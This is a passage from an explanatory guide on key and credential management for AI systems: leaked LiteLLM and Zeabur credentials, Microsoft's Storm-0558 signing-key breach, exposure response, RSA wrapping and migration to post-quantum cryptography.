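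Some systems accept an administrator key that is printed as an example in the software's public instructions. LiteLLM is open-source software that passes a company's requests to many AI providers, and its example administrator key is "sk-1234". The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, 294 of which accepted this key. Anyone could use the key to log in to one of these gateways as an administrator and reach the company's credentials for AI providers. In Wiz's tests, this access could extend to a cloud account.

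Sharing an encryption key is harder to undo than sharing access to a service. If 20 programs each have their own credential, the owner can revoke one and leave the others working. But if all 20 have a copy of the same data key, the owner can only cut one off by re-encrypting the data with a new key and giving that key to the other 19. Giving each program its own permission to use a master key in a KMS avoids most of this work.

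### Leaving a secret valid

#### LiteLLM's "master key"

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file on GitHub that contained a "master key" for the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. Despite its name, this was a credential for accessing the platform, not a key for encrypting other keys. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the published change and identified the exposed credentials it needed to revoke, but didn't revoke this one.

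The credential still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when an attacker used it to enter the platform. There the attacker found a GitHub token that the agents used to submit their changes. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before some sensitive changes, but not for changes made with this type of token.

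The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker then began adding code to temporary branches of two internal repositories at 22:11 UTC on 10 October. The code sent two engineers' GitHub tokens to the attacker, who deleted the records of the code's runs minutes later. Wang adds that the attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for AI service credentials.

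On 21 October, the attacker changed LiteLLM's release process to take the software from a lookalike repository under "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI". The attacker first tried to get the change approved in the usual way. When strict approval rules prevented this, they used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement earlier that week so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could then approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Wang notes that the owner's token could have removed the office requirement anyway, and believes the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention.

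The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, reached PyPI, the main public source of Python software, at about 11:39 UTC. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The malware collected credentials whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program being run didn't use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

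The number of victims is probably much smaller than 49,000, because automated build systems may download the same package many times. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release. But each infected machine could hold credentials for many services, and LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the release on an internet-connected computer to assume that the attacker had the credentials on it.

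Revoking the original credential in May would have closed this route with little disruption, because the platform was only an experiment. Even without revocation, a GitHub token limited to proposing changes to selected repositories would have kept the attacker from turning off the approval rules.

#### Zeabur's second break-in

After its August break-in, Zeabur tried to replace its credentials. On 4 September, its *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026) announced a "comprehensive rotation of relevant internal credentials and passwords". Lin went further, writing that the company had disabled or replaced every internal administrative key.

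Zeabur had missed some leaked internal credentials, and Heaton reports that an attacker used them to break in again on 14 and 15 October. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and hadn't changed since January 2024. The attacker read around 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts* (Lojo, 2026) gives the same number of accounts.

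孫 (2026) reports in *Zeabur宣布將停止營運 消保官：退費原則應以原支付貨幣返還* that Zeabur first thought the attacker had reached only its shared servers, but later found that the attacker had also entered some customers' dedicated servers. After reviewing Zeabur's security, the burden of running the platform and the investment needed to continue, its founder announced on 17 October that it would close by 31 December.

An expiry date would have protected Zeabur even though its staff forgot the tokens. With a 90-day limit, tokens from January 2024 would have stopped working by the end of that April. But programs fail if nobody renews their tokens in time, so a company that sets expiry dates needs to automate renewal.

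#### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

Signing keys can also stay valid for too long. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558, which the US government links to China, used an old Microsoft signing key to read other people's email. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings on the breach in 2024.

When a user logs in, Microsoft signs a token that identifies them, and the mail service checks the signature before opening their mailbox. Anyone with the private signing key can therefore create a valid token for another user without knowing their password. Microsoft had made this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks let it work for business and government accounts too. As with Microsoft's storage token, encryption at rest couldn't prevent the theft.

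Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. At the time, staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand. They stopped that year after the procedure contributed to a major outage, and they had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. Two years later, the group used the key to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 using detailed logs, which Microsoft then included only in its more expensive plans.

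The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, but neither the board nor Microsoft could determine how or when the group obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. In March 2024, it acknowledged that it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

Microsoft blocked the stolen key, corrected the mail service's checks and gave more customers access to the detailed logs. It later moved its token-signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs) and automated their replacement. It also moved the service that signs consumer tokens into trusted execution environments (TEEs). These changes make a key harder to copy and limit how long a stolen copy works. An intruder who took over the signing service might still get it to sign false tokens, but only until Microsoft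 removed the intruder's access.

### What to do after an exposure

A company that discovers an exposed secret should usually respond in this order:

1. Revoke it with the service that issued it. Deleting a credential from a repository or a supplier's website leaves it valid, as 蕃新聞 reports that the AI company Fireworks had to remind its customers in October. For a signing key, every program that checks signatures has to stop accepting it.
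2. Replace it with one that has a narrower scope and an expiry date.
3. Find every copy, and every other secret that someone could have reached with the exposed one.
4. Review how anyone used it while it was exposed.
5. If it was an encryption key, or gave access to one, re-encrypt the data that the thief could decrypt.

#### Revoking before replacing

Alibaba Cloud advises customers to create a new credential, move their programs to it, and then disable and delete the old one. This order avoids an outage, but the thief's copy keeps working until the old credential is disabled. It makes sense if the company can switch within minutes and sees no sign of misuse. Otherwise the company should revoke the old credential immediately and accept the outage, because thieves may start using a stolen credential within hours.

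Replacing credentials also fails if the intruder is still inside and can copy the new ones. LiteLLM assumed that the attacker had every token the company owned, and removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. Heaton advises anyone who ran the malicious LiteLLM version to replace their credentials from a clean machine.

#### Finding copies and reviewing use

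Heaton recommends keeping a list of every platform, build system and laptop that holds each production credential, and practising a full replacement. If the replacement takes more than an hour or breaks something, the company should fix the process before an emergency. A company can also compare each credential's creation date with the date of the break-in. At Zeabur, that check would have found administrator tokens from January 2024 that still worked after the August rotation, if the list included them.

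The review of past use should begin on the day the key was exposed, not the day the exposure was discovered, but logs may not go back that far. Alibaba Cloud's main activity log covers the last 90 days of an account's API calls, and customers have to check separate logs to see who read their stored files. The company had exposed its original credential 147 days before the malicious LiteLLM version appeared.

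#### Re-encrypting the data

If someone steals a credential that a KMS accepts, the company should revoke it and check the KMS log to see which data keys the thief unwrapped. The company needs to re-encrypt only the data those keys protect. Without a reliable log, it should assume the thief unwrapped every data key the credential could reach.

If the thief has the master key itself, the owner has to use new data keys to re-encrypt everything the master key protected, then delete the old copies. Re-wrapping the old data keys isn't enough, because the thief can unwrap any they copied, and can do so without calling the KMS. At one gigabyte per second, re-encrypting 50 TB of medical recordings would take about 14 hours.

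If whoever stole the key may already have the ciphertext, the company should treat the contents as stolen and tell the people affected. If the contents include passwords or API keys, it should revoke those before re-encrypting anything.

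## Replacing algorithms when cryptography weakens

Controls on who can use an encryption key work only if nobody can calculate the key. A thief who can work out a private key from the matching public key can decrypt on their own computer, without needing a credential or leaving a log entry, even if the KMS would refuse their request and the HSM erases its keys when somebody drills into it. The owner then has to replace the algorithm, because the thief could calculate a new key in the same way.

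### Where an AI system depends on public-key methods

Symmetric encryption, such as AES, protects most of the data in an AI system. Public-key methods mainly deliver keys and prove identities, but if they fail, an attacker may be able to get the keys to AES-encrypted data in storage.

| Part of the system | Usual method | What a thief could do if the public-key method failed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights, datasets and conversations | Symmetric | Nothing directly |
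| Data keys wrapped by an ordinary master key in Amazon's or Google's KMS | Symmetric | Nothing directly |
| Data keys wrapped by a master key in an ordinary Azure key vault | Public-key | Unwrap every data key they have copied |
| TLS connections | Public-key to agree on a session key, then symmetric | Decrypt traffic they have recorded |
| A data key on its way from the KMS to a TEE | Public-key | Read the data key |
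| Attestations, certificates, software releases and login tokens | Public-key signatures | Forge them |

The data key is easy to overlook while it is being sent to a TEE. An attacker who recorded the single message carrying it and copied the encrypted weights could later calculate the TEE's temporary private key and decrypt the whole model, even if the TEE erased that key years earlier.

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common families of public-key methods. AES-256 would be much harder to break. The best known quantum attack on it needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which would take roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion steps per second.

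Researchers keep looking for weaknesses in AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. The attack doesn't affect any system in use.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

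### RSA keys held by customers on Azure

OpenAI and Anthropic both use RSA to wrap data keys when a customer keeps its master key in Azure Key Vault. OpenAI's Oracle customers use a 256-bit AES key instead.

An RSA key pair starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q. The public key contains their product, n, and a number e. The private key contains a number d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Leaving out the random padding that real systems add, wrapping and unwrapping work like this:

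W = DEK<sup>e</sup> mod n

DEK = W<sup>d</sup> mod n

For example, take p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. If e = 3, then d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. A data key of 4 becomes W = 4<sup>3</sup> mod 33 = 31, and 31<sup>7</sup> mod 33 gives 4 again. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate d from the public key. Nobody has published a way to factor a 3,072-bit n in a useful time on an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer could do it.

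Suppose a thief has copied a bank's encrypted conversations and wrapped data keys from the AI company's storage, and can find p and q, the prime factors of the RSA modulus. The thief can then unwrap every data key without contacting the bank's KMS. Disabling or deleting the master key doesn't stop the thief, who can calculate the private key from the public one. Cryptographic erasure therefore isn't reliable when the wrapping uses RSA. Anthropic's instructions let customers keep the RSA key in an HSM, but that doesn't prevent this attack, which needs only the public key.

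### Copying ciphertext now and decrypting it later

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting ciphertext, hoping to decrypt it later. Storage is no obstacle, since a billion conversations of 10 KB each would take up only 10 TB.

How much this matters depends on how long the data has to stay secret.

| Asset | How long it may need to stay secret |
|---|---|
| A conversation about a planned merger | Until the companies announce it |
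| A conversation about an illness | The user's lifetime |
| A training dataset of medical recordings | The patients' lifetimes |
| Model weights | Until better models are widely available, perhaps a few years; longer if the model could help someone build a weapon |

Suppose a company needs m years to replace an old public-key method, its data must stay secret for s years, and attackers will be able to break the method in b years. Data that an attacker copies just before the replacement will become readable too early if

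m + s > b.

Suppose the company needs two years to replace the encryption method (m = 2) and the method will be broken in ten (b = 10). The merger conversation is safe if it must stay secret for one year (s = 1), and so are weights that must stay secret for five (s = 5). Medical recordings that must stay secret for 60 years (s = 60) are not safe, and they would still be exposed if the company replaced the method today, because 60 is more than 10. If the method were broken in five years instead (b = 5), the weights would be exposed for the last two years of their secrecy period.

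The attacker may also need a lot of computing time for each key. TLS normally uses a new key pair for every connection, so the attacker would probably choose a few valuable targets. A bank's RSA master key might wrap the data keys for years of conversations, which would make it a more attractive target than the key for a single connection.

### The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered flaws in some internet cryptography while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing programs that use the affected methods wouldn't remove them. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

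The companies haven't named the algorithms or disclosed their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. This secrecy gives defenders some time, but Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research.

Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods "several years out", but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that a hurried migration is expensive and can take important systems offline, so the earlier target is better evidence of how seriously the companies take the findings than the wording of their announcement. The promise covers the companies' own systems, and it isn't clear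 whether that includes the RSA keys in customers' Azure accounts.

### How governments responded

The US government had made the discoveries public three days earlier. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which the White House's cyber office (ONCD) issued with the two agencies, says the discoveries affect some cryptography in use but don't present an "immediate and widespread threat" to it. On the same day, the NSA told the operators of national security systems, the most sensitive US government networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

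*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, in its guidance, tells these operators to remove several methods the government hasn't approved, but doesn't say that anyone has broken or weakened them. For systems that operators can't upgrade yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a possible stopgap. Anthropic already requires RSA keys of at least that size on Azure. OpenAI's overview gives no minimum, so its customers should choose 3,072 bits or more for new keys.

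In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. British officials also saw no immediate threat. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* reports that the NCSC kept its target of 1 January 2031 for the most urgent work.

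A real weakness may not be an immediate threat. If breaking a method takes ten trillion years, an attack a million times faster still takes ten million years. But attacks tend to improve, and nobody has published how far these have progressed. Several people have published guesses about the algorithms, but a company can start migrating without knowing which guess is right, because it has to replace all its RSA and elliptic-curve methods anyway.

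### Moving to post-quantum methods

An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must use post-quantum methods for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, Matishak and Martin report. NIST decided in October to deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. NIST now plans a faster timetable, Soghoian writes.

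#### Making an inventory

The NSA recommends starting with a list of every public-key algorithm, digital signature and firmware check that a system depends on. An AI company's list would include its public TLS connections, the links between its data centres, its calls to the KMS, its customers' wrapping keys, and the attestations from its processors and GPUs. For each entry, the company should record what data it protects, how long that data must stay secret and who can change the algorithm. This will often be a chip maker, a cloud provider or a customer.

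#### Hybrid key exchange

The company should change how connections agree on keys early, because every day of delay lets attackers record more traffic that they may be able to decrypt later. In a hybrid exchange, the two computers agree on one secret, s<sub>1</sub>, with an established method and another, s<sub>2</sub>, with ML-KEM. They then calculate the session key from both:

K = Hash(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, messages exchanged)

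An attacker has to break both methods to find K. This is useful because researchers have spent less time trying to break ML-KEM, which is newer. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in the structured lattices that these standards use. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they are withholding are unrelated to this research.

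If the established method fails, a hybrid connection is only as strong as ML-KEM, but that is better than using the established method alone. Ivezic reports that NIST has confirmed a way to certify hybrid exchange under FIPS 140, the standard that covers HSMs. A server may fall back to the established method alone when the other computer doesn't support ML-KEM, so the company should log those connections and eventually refuse them.

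#### New wrapping keys

For stored data, the company can often avoid post-quantum algorithms by wrapping its data keys with a 256-bit symmetric master key. After re-wrapping them, it should check that programs can still read the data. It should also store the algorithm's name beside each wrapped key, so that it can change algorithms again without guessing which one each file uses. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommends planning for such changes because cryptography is now developing faster than organisations are used to.

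Customers with RSA keys on Azure can't replace the algorithm on their own. Rotating the key only creates another RSA version, Anthropic doesn't let customers switch to a different key, and switching at OpenAI can make old conversations unreadable. The AI company would have to accept a new kind of key and re-wrap the existing data keys under the new master key while both master keys still worked. Until then, a customer could start a new workspace with a symmetric key in Amazon's or Google's KMS, but its old conversations would still depend on the RSA key.

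Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle run the four KMS products that OpenAI supports, and all four companies signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) on 2 December. The statement supports a faster migration but gives no dates for any product. A KMS may protect its connections with a post-quantum method and still offer only RSA for wrapping, so a customer should ask separately about post-quantum support for connections, master keys, signatures and attestation checks.

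#### New signatures and hardware

A forged signature works only while some program still accepts its algorithm, and recording signatures now doesn't help an attacker who breaks the algorithm later. Operators can therefore usually replace signature algorithms after key exchange algorithms.

Hardware is the exception, because companies keep servers for years. An attacker who could calculate a chip's private attestation key from the matching public key could forge attestations without the physical access that TEE.fail needed. A list of approved machines wouldn't stop this, because the attacker could calculate an approved machine's attestation key too.

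The NSA warns that the built-in keys a device uses to check its firmware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A server bought in 2027 and used for five years would still be running after the 2031 deadline for signatures. The company should therefore make post-quantum support a condition of purchase now, and check that the device has enough memory for later changes. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the middle version of ML-DSA takes 3,309. NIST has also standardised signatures based on hash functions, which could serve as a replacement if lattice-based signatures such as ML-DSA weakened.

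#### Retiring the old keys

The company isn't finished until its programs stop accepting the old methods. If a server accepts both old and new signatures, an attacker who can forge the old kind can still use them. The company also has to delete the old wrapped keys, including those in backups, before it destroys the old master key. If it destroys the master key first and has missed a file, it may lose that data permanently.

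None of this protects a copy that a thief already has. Even after re-wrapping, a thief who breaks the old RSA wrapping gets the data key, which decrypts the stolen ciphertext and anything the company has since encrypted with that key. New data keys would protect only the later data. If a company knows that someone has copied both ciphertext and its RSA-wrapped data keys, it should revoke any credentials in that data now and plan for the rest to become readable.
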